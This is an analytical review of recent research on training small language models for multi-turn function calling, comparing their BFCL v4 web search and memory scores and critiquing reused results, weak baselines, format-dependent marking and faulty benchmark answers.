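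Five of these models, CoALM, xLAM-2, BitAgent, ToolACE-2 and watt-tool, are specialists that anyone can download. Three newer training methods start from the same Llama model. *From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HardGen, which builds training data around tools that small models use badly. *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Environment Tuning, which trains models on BFCL v3 problems with more helpful error messages. *RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described a method that generates new problems during training.

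Each cell below gives the web search score, the memory score and, in brackets, their mean, all in per cent. Each column comes from a different paper.

| Model | Hao and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.00 / 10.75 (6.88) | 1.00 / 15.91 (8.46) | 2.50 / 11.60 (7.05) | – |
| CoALM-8B | 0.00 / 2.80 (1.40) | – | – | – |
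| xLAM-2-8b-fc-r | 6.50 / 13.98 (10.24) | 5.00 / 13.33 (9.17) | 5.00 / 13.33 (9.17) | – |
| BitAgent-8B | 4.00 / 12.47 (8.24) | 4.50 / 10.32 (7.41) | 4.50 / 10.32 (7.41) | 4.00 / 12.47 (8.24) |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 8.50 / 18.49 (13.50) | 9.00 / 22.80 (15.90) | 8.90 / 22.60 (15.75) | 9.00 / 20.65 (14.83) |
| watt-tool-8B | – | 4.00 / 13.33 (8.67) | – | 4.00 / 8.60 (6.30) |
| Llama + HardGen | 16.00 / 24.84 (20.42) | – | – | – |
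| Llama + Environment Tuning | – | 15.00 / 18.06 (16.53) | 15.00 / 18.06 (16.53) | – |
| Llama + RODS | – | – | 15.50 / 20.50 (18.00) | – |

### HardGen: data from the tools that models get wrong

HardGen follows nearly the same steps as FunReason-MT, which several of the same researchers built, but it first identifies tools that small models fail on. Hao and colleagues generated a sequence of calls and a hard query for each of 2,095 tools, then gave the queries to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They put the 1,204 tools that both models failed on into the graph from which HardGen samples its training sequences.

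The remaining steps match FunReason-MT's, with up to three attempts to reason towards the right calls. They produce 27,000 trajectories averaging 3.21 calls each. The written reasoning depends heavily on the hint that describes the advanced tool. The best generator found the right calls within three attempts 89% of the time with the hint, while no generator reached 32% without it.

Hao and colleagues print the same ticket-buying example as Xu and colleagues, except that the model looks up both zip codes and waits for the results before buying the ticket. This is a better lesson for web search than inventing the codes in advance.

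The training uses RL with a reward of 1 if the model's answer has the required format and its calls exactly match the reference, and 0 otherwise. An answer with two correct calls and one wrong argument therefore earns 0. If the reference contains no call, the model earns 1 only by making none.

Hao and colleagues also split each trajectory at every response, so the model always continues from a correct history and never has to recover from its own mistakes. The method is RL, but it uses a fixed set of synthetic examples. It differs from imitation mainly because the model can find its own reasoning and training makes its wrong answers less probable.

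### Environment Tuning: 400 problems and better error messages

Lu and colleagues used no example dialogues. They divided BFCL v3's 800 multi-turn problems in half, with 100 problems from each of the four parts for training and the rest for testing. The model then made its own attempts in BFCL's simulated software, in four stages:

1. The model learns to write valid calls. Its reward depends on the format of its answers and on the proportion of its calls that have valid arguments.
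2. It practises on the base problems and gets corrective messages when a call fails.
3. It practises on all four parts, still with the corrective messages.
4. It continues on the same problems with BFCL's ordinary error messages, which are the ones it will see in the test.

The corrective messages give the reason a call failed. If the model tries to price a flight with invented airport codes, BFCL's travel tool reports only that no route is available. The modified tool reports that the codes are invalid, which suggests looking them up. When the model gives the delete command a full path, the ordinary error implies that the file doesn't exist, while the modified error states that the command doesn't accept paths.

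From the second stage on, the reward counts the user turns that the model completes correctly:

$$R_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{state}} \, r_t^{\text{exec}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $r_t^{\text{state}}$ is 1 if the software is in the right state after turn $t$, and $r_t^{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the calls returned the right results. A model that gets three turns out of four right receives a reward of 0.75, whereas under BFCL's scoring the whole problem would count as wrong. Partial credit matters because a group of attempts that all score zero gives GRPO no training signal. When Lu and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward in the third stage, scores on the missing-function and missing-parameter parts stayed close to zero.

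Training in stages also helped, at least on BFCL v3. Ordinary GRPO on all 400 problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 7.00% to 17.42%, while the full curriculum raised it to 36.92%. Lu and colleagues ran these comparisons only on v3, so it is unclear which part of the training produces the gain on web search.

### RODS: new problems at the edge of the model's ability

A fixed set of 400 problems becomes less useful as training goes on, because the model consistently solves more and more of them. Fang and colleagues designed RODS (reward-driven online data synthesis) to replace those problems with new ones of the right difficulty.

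The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and RODS averages their turn-by-turn rewards. A problem with an average above 0.85 counts as mastered, and one below 0.20 counts as still too hard. RODS ranks the problems in between by $4\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. This score is 1 at an average of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 0.85. RODS uses the highest-ranked problems as seeds for new ones.

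For each seed, a language model plans a new sequence of functions with a similar structure and invents a story to connect them. A program runs the sequence in a copy of the training environment and adjusts the starting conditions if a call fails. Using other prompts, a language model then writes the user's messages and checks the result. The new problem enters training at the start of the next pass through the data and is removed when its average reward rises above 0.95 or falls below 0.20.

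In one printed example, the seed problem is to convert litres to gallons, then start the car's engine, then find the distance from San Francisco to Rivermist. The new problem involves a different conversion, a request for four gallons of fuel, and planning a drive from Crescent Hollow to Autumnville. Both problems use functions from the same simulated car. RODS therefore gives the model more practice with BFCL's tools, so its v3 score is a held-in result.

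On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RODS reached 56.00% on the v3 test, compared with 50.00% for the same training on the fixed 400 problems and 51.25% for training on new problems generated from randomly chosen seeds. The equivalent comparison for Llama is unreliable. Fang and colleagues list 28.25% for training on the fixed problems without corrective messages, but this score and its four components are identical to those that Lu and colleagues published for full Environment Tuning. The Qwen2.5-7B scores are also identical, so the numbers are probably mislabeled.

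### Similar web search scores from very different training

HardGen, Environment Tuning and RODS bring Llama to almost the same web search score. The trained models scored 32, 30 and 31 out of 200, while the base model scored 6, 2 and 5 in the same papers. These gains are too large to be noise, because each is more than three times its standard error even if the two search settings amount to only 100 independent questions.

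The similarity is surprising because the methods had very different effects on multi-turn function calling. HardGen raised Llama's v3 multi-turn score by 42 points, from 11.12% to 53.10%, while Environment Tuning raised it by 23 points, from 5.48% to 28.25%. Yet the HardGen model got only two more web search questions right. The connection between multi-turn and web search scores is even weaker among the specialists. In Lu and colleagues' tests, xLAM-2 scored 70.50% on v3 multi-turn and 5.00% on web search, while the Llama model from Environment Tuning scored far lower on v3 but three times as high on web search.

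Most of the gain may therefore come from something that all three methods teach early on. One candidate is continuing to work on a task over several steps, especially after a setback. Lu and colleagues point out that BFCL's web search environment makes some requests fail at random to imitate an unreliable network, and a model that stops at the first error will get those questions wrong. Learning how to write a call probably isn't the explanation, because the base Llama model already scored 77.38% on single-turn items in Hao and colleagues' tests.

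*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model giving up in this way. The user wants the price of an economy flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct guesses the airport codes, gets the message that no route is available, and tells the user that there is no direct flight. After training, it makes the same wrong guess but then looks up both codes, tries again and finds the price. Learning to check and correct a failed call in this way could help on almost any agent task.

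Environment Tuning improved web search almost entirely when the search results included snippets, which are extracts of the pages. Lu and colleagues applied it to Llama, ToolACE-2 and watt-tool. With snippets, the three models together went from 19 correct answers out of 300 to 62. Without snippets, they went from 9 to 12. The models got better at searching and using what the search returned, but there is little sign that they got better at opening long pages and finding the answer there.

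### Memory: four scores for one unchanged model

ToolACE-2's weights are fixed, so its memory score should be about the same in every paper. The four papers in the table report 18.49%, 20.65%, 22.60% and 22.80%. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 20 correct answers out of 465. Llama's score varies more, from 10.75% to 15.91%, or from 50 correct answers to 74.

The scores differ even more for individual memory stores. With the recursive summary, watt-tool scored 8.39% in Xu and colleagues' paper and 22.58% in Lu and colleagues'. The groups are connected, as Chenyi Zhuang of Ant Group is an author of all four papers. The causes could include random sampling, different versions of the test software and different prompts, but none of the papers investigates them.

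Some agreement in the table is also misleading, because two of the papers almost certainly reused earlier scores instead of running the tests again. Fang and colleagues give exactly the same scores as Lu and colleagues for xLAM-2, BitAgent and Environment Tuning, and Hao and colleagues give exactly the same scores as Xu and colleagues for BitAgent. ToolACE-2's web search score of 8.90% in Fang and colleagues' table cannot come from a single run, since it would require 17.8 correct answers out of 200.

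Reusing another paper's scores can change the size of a gain. Lu and colleagues measured Llama's memory score at 15.91% before Environment Tuning and 18.06% after it, a gain of 2.15 points. Fang and colleagues reused the 18.06% but listed it beside their own base score of 11.60%, so the gain appears to be 6.46 points. RODS's memory gain is 8.90 points over Fang and colleagues' base score but would be only 4.59 points over Lu and colleagues'. HardGen's gain of 14.09 points would shrink to 8.93, which is still substantial.

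Memory scores for the same unmodified model thus differ between papers by more than two or three points, so a gain of that size means very little if the base and trained models' scores come from different papers. The gain could still be real if one team tested both models with the same software, preferably several times.

This also limits what we can conclude from the ranking of the methods. In Fang and colleagues' own table, ToolACE-2 scores 22.60% on memory and RODS scores 20.50%. The gap is too small to show that ToolACE-2 is better, but RODS has no demonstrated advantage on memory over a model trained by imitation. There is also no good evidence that RODS improves on Environment Tuning in web search or memory. It earned one more mark out of 200 on web search, and its lead of 2.44 points on memory depends on a score taken from another paper.

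The averages don't show that results moved in different directions across the memory stores. After Environment Tuning, Llama's correct answers rose from 9 to 27 with the key-value store and from 24 to 41 with the vector store, but fell from 41 to 16 with the recursive summary. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the original and tuned models had no correct answers in common, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries.

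FunReason-MT changed in the opposite direction. It improved greatly with the recursive summary but gave no correct answers with the vector store, so training on multi-turn function calls evidently has no single effect on memory. Environment Tuning might help more with the key-value and vector stores because it rewards models for getting information through calls, whereas the summary mostly requires them to keep rewriting a text. The results for the other two models only partly fit this explanation. All three improved with the key-value store, but ToolACE-2 got worse with the vector store and watt-tool improved slightly with the summary.

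### Does imitation collapse while reinforcement learning generalises?

Lu and colleagues argue from their results that SFT on synthetic trajectories makes a model overfit, while training through interaction teaches it to solve problems more generally. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), Chu and colleagues had already argued that RL generalizes better than SFT. That paper did not study tool use, as Lv, Wu and colleagues point out in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026).

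Lu and colleagues' main evidence is that xLAM-2 scored 70.50% on v3 but 5.00% on web search. They call this a "dramatic performance collapse", and they still refer to a collapse in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026. But the two scores come from different tests, and web search is much harder for every small model. Judging whether training did any damage requires a comparison with the base model, Llama, on the same test. Llama scored 1.00% on web search in the same table, and all four imitation-trained specialists scored higher, from 4.00% to 9.00%.

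Whether tool training appears to help or hurt memory depends on which base score for Llama is used. In Lu and colleagues' table, Llama scores 15.91%. xLAM-2, BitAgent and watt-tool all score below that, which suggests that imitation did some harm, though ToolACE-2 scores well above it. In Hao and colleagues' table, Llama scores only 10.75%, and xLAM-2, BitAgent and ToolACE-2 all beat it. CoALM is the only specialist with a clear loss, scoring 0.00% on web search and 2.80% on memory.

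RL did produce the highest web search scores, but the comparison with the specialists is not a comparison between RL and SFT. The models differ in at least three other respects:

- **Data.** The specialists learned from various synthetic datasets, while Environment Tuning used problems written for BFCL itself.
- **Tools.** Environment Tuning and RODS trained models in the simulated software that BFCL v3 uses. The specialists' training sets had their own collections of tools.
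- **Amount of training.** None of the papers matches the number of examples, the number of attempts or the computing time between its own method and the specialists.

HardGen weakens the argument, because it has the best mean score in the table and was trained on the kind of fixed, synthetic trajectories that Lu and colleagues blame for overfitting. Hao and colleagues do not report v4 results for an imitation-trained Llama model, which would have shown how much of HardGen's result depends on RL. FunReason-MT comes closer to such a test, since its web search score rose from 5% to 9% after SFT and to 16% after RL. But the RL was added on top of the SFT, so the second gain may come from the extra training rather than the change in training type.

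Lv and colleagues compared the two methods on more equal terms. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT and by GRPO in the same sandbox of map queries and calculations, with comparable amounts of compute, until both versions had stopped improving on familiar tasks. Then they changed the tools and the feedback, for example by replacing tool names with random identifiers and changing a tool's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1.

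Both versions got worse, in different ways. The SFT version relied too much on familiar names and sequences of calls. The RL version was better at working from the tools' descriptions, but had trouble recognising impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues also found that SFT became more robust when they added errors and altered names to its training trajectories. Some of the weakness attributed to imitation may therefore come from training data that contains nothing unexpected.

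### SEAL and the missing control

None of the Llama experiments shows how ordinary RL on the same problems affects web search and memory. Hu and colleagues ran this control with Qwen models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 BFCL v3 problems, once with plain GRPO and once with their own method, SEAL, and used BFCL v4 only for testing.

BFCL v3's 800 multi-turn problems are 200 scenarios in four versions each. Hu and colleagues kept all four versions of a scenario on the same side of the split between training and test data. Lu and colleagues describe their split only as 100 problems from each part. If they chose at random within each part, about seven in eight of their test problems had another version of the same scenario in the training set.

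SEAL keeps BFCL's pass-or-fail reward but also diagnoses why an attempt failed. After each attempt, fixed rules give every turn a label, such as an unnecessary call, a missing call or a wrong final state. Based on these labels, SEAL adds general advice about the most common failures to the next round of training, such as dealing with a stated prerequisite before trying again. The model doesn't get this advice at test time. SEAL also uses the labels to multiply each attempt's GRPO score by a weight between 0.5 and 2, so that failures with an obvious remedy have more influence on training.

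| Model | BFCL v3 multi-turn | Web search | Memory | τ²-bench mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75 | 0.00 | 9.38 | 9.64 |
| + plain RL | 9.25 | 0.50 | 11.26 | 10.60 |
| + SEAL | 14.00 | 2.00 | 15.26 | 11.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00 | 6.50 | 11.83 | 16.11 |
| + plain RL | 30.75 | 7.50 | 13.02 | 17.19 |
| + SEAL | 40.25 | 9.50 | 15.92 | 20.79 |

Plain RL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's v3 score by 16.75 points but its web search score by only 1 point, or two more correct answers. Its memory score rose by 1.19 points, which is well within the noise. RL on multi-turn function calls evidently doesn't automatically improve general agent skills, and in other environments it has lowered held-out scores.

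SEAL did better on every test, but its gains on v4 are small and come from one training run per condition. The larger model's web search score rose by 3 points, which is about one standard error even if all 200 marks are independent. Its memory score rose by 4.09 points, which is between one and two standard errors, depending on how independent the marks are. Memory scores rose by a similar amount in both models, which makes the gains somewhat more credible than a gain in only one model would be.

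The web search gains are also far smaller than Llama's 13 or 14 points. Llama may have had more to gain from basic persistence because it began with almost no correct answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began with none and reached only 2%. A small model may lack the knowledge or reading ability to finish a search even after it has learned to keep going.

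### How far BFCL v4 is from BFCL v3

Lu, Fang, Hu and their colleagues all treat v4 as out-of-distribution for models trained on v3 problems, which is reasonable as far as the tasks are concerned. Lu and colleagues add that the v4 questions came out after their base models' training data, so the models can't have memorised them.

But training on BFCL v3 covers much of what v4 requires. It exposes the model to the benchmark's format for function descriptions and results, and teaches it to keep making calls until it has something to report. The specialist models were trained on other datasets with different conventions. Part of Environment Tuning's advantage over them could therefore come from familiarity with BFCL, and the v4 scores alone are not enough to measure that part.

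τ²-bench, a benchmark from another team, is less similar to the training tasks. It simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, where the agent has to talk to a user, follow the company's rules and change records with tools. In Fang and colleagues' tests, Llama averaged 19.46% before training, 22.17% after Environment Tuning and 25.00% after RODS. The largest gain was in telecoms, where RODS raised the score from 22.50% to 33.00%.

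SEAL's largest gain on τ²-bench was on the shop tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16.67% to 26.32%, compared with 19.30% after plain RL. The shop scores all match whole numbers of successes out of 114 tasks, so the model went from 19 successes to 30. That increase is a little less than two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The τ²-bench gains suggest some transfer beyond BFCL, but they are modest, and the model still fails most of the tasks.

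The specialists' results on τ²-bench support Lu and colleagues' warning about imitation better than any BFCL v4 result does. Fang and colleagues list ToolACE-2 and BitAgent at 15.00% on the airline tasks and 7.50% on the telecoms tasks, at most half the untrained Llama model's scores. xLAM-2 did well on the shop and airline tasks, but its training included an earlier version of them. It scored 12.50% on the telecoms tasks, well below Llama's 22.50%. Hu and colleagues list watt-tool at 5.00% on the telecoms tasks.

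These scores call for some caution. Fang and colleagues give ToolACE-2 and BitAgent identical scores in all three domains, whereas Hu and colleagues give ToolACE-2 a higher score than BitAgent in the shop domain, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. The base model and the specialists may also have taken slightly different tests, because the specialists' scores are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 tasks per domain, but Llama's shop score of 5.88% is not. Still, all four specialists scored below the base model on telecoms, so narrow training on function calls probably reduced their ability to handle long conversations somewhat.

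ACEBench's agent test, which places the model in another simulated environment, adds little evidence. Lu and colleagues report an average of 1.65% for xLAM-2, while Fang and colleagues report 9.15%, a difference larger than most of the gains either team reports. Fang and colleagues report 11.15% for RODS and 11.00% for ToolACE-2, effectively a tie. Lu and colleagues emphasise that Environment Tuning nearly doubled ToolACE-2's average, from 8.34% to 15.00%. The whole increase comes from the multi-step part, where the scores are consistent with the model going from two successes to six on 30 tasks.

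## How far scores depend on format, wording and marking

Environment Tuning trained its models at length on BFCL's conventions, and learning a test's conventions can raise a model's score even if nothing else about the model changes. BFCL v4's format-sensitivity test doesn't count toward the overall score, so a model that depends heavily on one format isn't ranked lower for it.

### Right calls in the wrong wrapper

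In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) measured how much a format instruction changes scores when no model is trained. They gave several models 300 single-turn BFCL items, first with no added instruction and then with a short one telling the model to answer in JSON, a common data format, with the function under the key `name` and its inputs under `arguments`. The instruction included a schematic example but no advice on choosing tools.

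| Model | No instruction | Format instruction | Replies already using `name` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 62.7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.3% | 87.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 79.3% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 69.7% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3% | 60.3% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.3% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.7% | 64.3% | 16% |

Without the instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored half as much as the 8-billion-parameter one. It mostly chose the right functions and arguments but wrote them under keys that the marking didn't accept. When Chen and colleagues also accepted those keys, the larger model's gain from the instruction shrank from 65 points to 5.7. Qwen3-8B's gain shrank from 21.3 points to 11.7, so the instruction helped that model in some other way too. A different instruction, 14 words long, to use the key `function` instead of `name` lowered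 Qwen3-8B's score by 39.7 points.

The same experiment included "skills", which are written instructions that GPT-4o distilled from successful answers by a much larger Qwen model. A skill raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.3 points, less than the format instruction alone did, so the gain may not reflect know-how transferred from the larger model. Chen and colleagues then had another model write a new skill from a mixture of good and bad answers. It explained how to choose a function but didn't name the keys, and it lowered the score by 7.7 points. The writer and the examples both changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to a single cause. Still, synthetic training data consists of successful calls, from which a model learns format and judgement together.

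These effects are largest when the prompt does not specify the format. With BFCL's official prompt, which states the format, Qwen3-8B already scored near the maximum on a sample of non-live items, and the skill did not reliably improve its score. Published BFCL scores should therefore be less affected, at least for models that follow the official prompt well.

Format can also make a model look worse on a different benchmark. API-Bank, another function-calling test, expects calls in square brackets. Telling Qwen models to use BFCL's JSON format lowered their API-Bank score from 50.2% to 7.5%, and converting the same replies to brackets raised it to 51.0%. Some of the specialists' low scores on τ²-bench could have a similar cause.

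The format template in a prompt can determine whether a model calls a tool at all. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would open its reply with the marker for a tool call. The probability was 0.85 with the full prompt, below one in a million with the tool descriptions but no format template, and almost 1 with the template but no tools.

### Reworded requests and similar tools

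In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) changed the requests and the tool lists. They took 200 single-turn BFCL cases and had Llama 3.1-70B reword each request without changing its meaning or any of its values. One of the two researchers checked 50 of the rewrites and found no errors.

A second version kept the original requests but added about three related functions to each list, which raised the average from 2.7 functions to 5.6. One request asks for the most points a player has scored in a single NBA game. The added functions cover career points and historical records, so the model has to work out which function answers the question. A filter removed any new function that did the same job as the original.

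Rewording lowered the scores of all nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell the least, by 7 points from 91.5% to 84.5%, and IBM's Granite-3.1-8B fell the most, by 17.5 points from 94.5% to 77.0%. The added functions lowered scores by between 1 point, for Qwen2.5-72B, and 7.5 points, for Granite. One point is two cases out of 200, so the smallest of these drops could be chance. The row for Claude 3.5 Haiku is unreliable, because it lists the same scores as GPT-4o mini's row but different percentage drops.

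Most of the drop in scores after rewording came from the marking. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were parameter values that didn't match the reference. For example, one request asked about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the checker accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". When the reworded request mentioned "Miami,FL", models passed "Miami, FL" to the function and were marked wrong. A model could gain points by learning to write values the way BFCL's references do, without understanding requests any better.

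The failures with added functions were more often real mistakes. For example, one model was asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League and called a function that returns the whole league table, when another function would have returned the club's ranking directly.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning, possibly with a language model as the judge. Language-model judges also make errors. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites an audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues that found a 20% mismatch between human judgements and BFCL v4's language-model marking.

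### Function masking

Training can also make a model depend on function and parameter names. If the training data contain a function called `fetch_data` that reads a database, the model may later choose any function with that name, even one that does something else. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hammer* by replacing the function and parameter names in Seal-Tools, a function-calling benchmark, with random strings. The score of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model specialised in function calling, fell sharply, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

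Their remedy, function masking, makes the same replacement during training. A function such as `get_weather(city)` might become `k7qz(p3x)`, with its description unchanged and the reference answer altered to match. The method also randomises default values and moves them into the descriptions. The model must then read the descriptions to choose correctly.

Lin and colleagues trained their Hammer models this way on 60,000 existing examples and 7,500 new ones in which no function fits the request. The Hammer models lost much less than xLAM when the test names were random. Hammer-7B also scored higher than xLAM-7B-fc on BFCL v2 (83.92% vs. 79.41%) and on average across other function-calling benchmarks (76.2 vs. 67.7). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of masking, because Hammer was also trained on the new examples.

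Little later evidence supports masking as a training method. *ToolPRM* (2025) masked part of the training data for a model that guides another model as it writes function calls. Masking raised the BFCL average from 84.90% to 85.61%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. *AdaReasoner* (2026) used random names for visual reasoning tools and also reworded their descriptions.

Other studies have also renamed tools only at test time, with different results. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) gave generic names to the tools of an agent that fixes failed software builds, and its success rate fell only from 74.0% to 73.5%. Hiding keywords in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4%. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), names such as "func" plus a number caused a slight drop on one dataset and severe failures on two others. Names evidently matter much more for some sets of tools than for others, so a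 small drop on one set is weak evidence that the drop will be small on another.

Lv and colleagues found that their SFT model relied on familiar tool names more than their RL model did. In another test, they kept a familiar name but rewrote the description to forbid using the tool. A model that still calls the tool is following the name and ignoring the description.

### Three training sets tested on one another

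If function-calling skill transferred easily, a model trained on one synthetic dataset should do well on another with the same kinds of request. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*. They built a dataset of 1,793 examples with more varied phrasing and argument values than usual. They then trained one copy of Llama on this dataset, one on 1,793 examples from ToolACE and one on 1,793 examples from APIGen.

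A language model marked the answers on the three datasets, and BFCL's own checker marked the non-live Python items from BFCL.

| Trained on | APIGen | ToolACE | New dataset | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 73.2% | 67.0% | – | 85.2% |
| ToolACE | 69.0% | – | 46.8% | 77.8% |
| APIGen | – | 63.2% | 48.8% | 77.1% |
| No training | – | – | – | 38.3% |

All of these tests are single-turn, so they measure near transfer, but the results were still uneven. On parallel requests, where one message requires several independent calls, the model trained on ToolACE scored 77.5% on BFCL, 70.7% on APIGen and only 14.2% on the new dataset. The models' ability to withhold calls was also narrow. All three made no call on more than 92% of the BFCL items where no function fits, but they scored between 28.5% and 69.4% on the no-call requests in one another's datasets.

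Some of the low scores may reflect harder questions. Greenstein and colleagues consider their dataset the hardest, partly because its lists include wrong functions that closely resemble the right one. They don't report how each model scored on the dataset it was trained on, so the loss from changing datasets is unknown. But difficulty can't explain differences between two models on the same test. On single calls in the new dataset, the ToolACE model scored 65.9% and the APIGen model 51.4%, so the choice of training set made a 14.5-point difference even on the simplest kind of request. Gains on web search are unlikely to be more dependable, because web search requires far more than a correct call.

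### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

The untrained Llama model scored 50.0% on simple Python calls in the same experiment. Of the 1,000 items that require a call, it got 472 right and the model trained on the new dataset got 834 right, a gain of 36 percentage points.

Other tests suggest that the same base model could achieve much of this gain without training. Hao and colleagues found that it scored 77.38% on BFCL's single-turn items. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it scored 45.3% with no format instruction and 62.7% with one. The item sets differ, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but if the true baseline were near 77%, the gain would fall from 36 points to about 6.

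A simple formula shows how this happens. Let $f$ be the share of replies that satisfy the checker's rules about form, and let $a$ be the accuracy of the choices in those replies. The score is

$$S = f \times a$$

If $a$ stays at 80% while training raises $f$ from 60% to 100%, the score goes from 48% to 80%, even though the model chooses functions and arguments no better than before.

Unreadable replies probably weren't the main problem for Llama. It got only 3 of the 240 no-call items right, and a reply that the software couldn't read as a call would normally have counted as correct on those items, so the model was evidently producing recognisable calls almost every time. Its failures could have come from errors inside the calls, such as values of the wrong type, or from a prompt that led it to make a call whatever the request. Learning when not to call accounts for 220 of the 582 extra correct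 answers after training. That improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the model uses a tool.

The weak baseline doesn't affect Greenstein and colleagues' main result, which compares the three trained models with one another. But it matters if someone uses the difference between 38.3% and 85.2% to measure how much ability training added.

Small formatting errors can matter more in web search because one question takes several calls. A model that gets each call right 80% of the time and can't recover from errors completes five in a row about 33% of the time. At 97% per call, it completes them 86% of the time, so it would finish 2.6 times as many searches without being any better at research. The real effect is probably smaller, because search functions are simpler than many of the others in BFCL and models can sometimes retry.

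### From multi-turn training to single calls

*SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a method for generating multi-turn training dialogues. It labels each function-call argument as part of the starting state, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message or a new value. In one dialogue, the user asks to see the accounts they follow, then posts a message, then asks to mention all those accounts in it. The last call needs the account names from the first turn and the message's number from the second. A program runs each call as soon as it is generated and retries any that fail. A language model writes the user's messages afterwards.

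SFT on about 9,000 of these dialogues raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the base model of FunReason-MT, from 22.1% to 30.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. This is a held-in gain, since the dialogues use BFCL's own simulated software. Most of the gain seems to come from the labels, because training on the same amount of data without them produced only 24.0%. Xu and colleagues reported 15.75% for the same base model, and measured from that score the gain would be almost 15 points instead of 8.

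Single-turn scores rose only slightly, from 84.36% to 84.88% on non-live items and from 75.41% to 75.95% on live ones. The standard error of each score is about one point, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero, though Tian and colleagues interpret the gains as a mild but consistent sign of out-of-distribution generalisation. The results suggest that training on long dialogues did not seriously harm performance on single calls. They also fit the account of weak baselines, because this base model already handled most single calls correctly and had few errors of form left to fix.

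Multi-turn and single-turn scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), SFT on uncleaned data raised the multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.0% but cut the non-live single-turn score from 88.0% to 31.4%. On items that offer several functions, the score fell from 94.5% to 7.0%, while on non-live items where no function fits, it rose from 88.8% to 95.8%. A model that often fails to produce a usable call would show this pattern, because producing no call is marked correct when no function fits. The multi-turn and no-call scores alone would have made the damaged model look better than the base model. Cleaning the data brought the non-live score back to within 3.3 points of the base model's.

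### Wrong and outdated answers in the web search test

In some entries of BFCL v4's web search test, the accepted answer disagrees with the stored steps that should lead to it. One question asks for the richest billionaire, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. In the stored steps, the tea is Da Hong Pao, the country is China and the billionaire is Zhong Shanshan. The only accepted answer is Zhang Yiming, so a model that followed the steps exactly would be marked wrong. The steps probably come from an older ranking, since both men have held first place.

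Another question asks for the release date of the AI model with the best result on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, as of January 2025. The steps identify OpenAI's o3 but then switch to the smaller o3-mini, so the accepted answer is o3-mini's release date, 31 January 2025. OpenAI released o3 in April, so the correct date would be marked wrong. A third question depends on which large American company had the highest revenue growth in 2024, but the page cited for the answer appears to rank companies by share price.

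The list of accepted answers can also be too narrow. One question asks what country Donald Trump's first wife was born in. Its list includes "Czechoslovakia" and several abbreviations but not "Czech Republic", the country her birthplace is in today.

Other answers become harder to find as the web changes. One test question is who, as of April 2025, ran the company with the largest stake in the maker of a lemonade powder. The accepted answer is Warren Buffett, but he stepped down as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway at the end of 2025, and a search now brings up his successor. Another question, about the president of the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't give a date, so its accepted answer will become wrong when someone else takes the job.

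Faults like these lower the scores of both the base model and the trained model, so they don't create a gain by themselves. They can distort a gain if a team tests the two models months apart, or if training changes how a model phrases its answers. Some questions are also easy to guess. A model may name Warren Buffett from memory, and when a base model gets only four answers out of 100 right, a few lucky guesses can make up most of its score. Running the test with the search tool switched off would show how many questions the model gets right without searching.

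### Controls that separate format from ability

The most direct control is a second model trained only on the format of function calls. A team would train the same base model for the same number of steps on trivial requests, each with one obvious function and all its values supplied, then run the web search and memory tests. Any gain over this model would have to come from something beyond learning to write calls. The papers on FunReason-MT, HardGen, Environment Tuning, RODS, SEAL and SAP don't report such a baseline. Lu and colleagues could get close to one by testing web search and memory at the end of Environment Tuning's first stage, which rewards valid calls.

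Chen and colleagues put the format instruction in the prompt. They also tried adding a larger model's successful calls to the prompt as worked examples, which raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.7 points but lowered Qwen3-32B's by 20.3. A fair baseline would therefore be the higher of the base model's scores with and without examples. If a prompt matches the gain from training, the training may still have taught the model something useful, but the gain is no longer evidence that it did.

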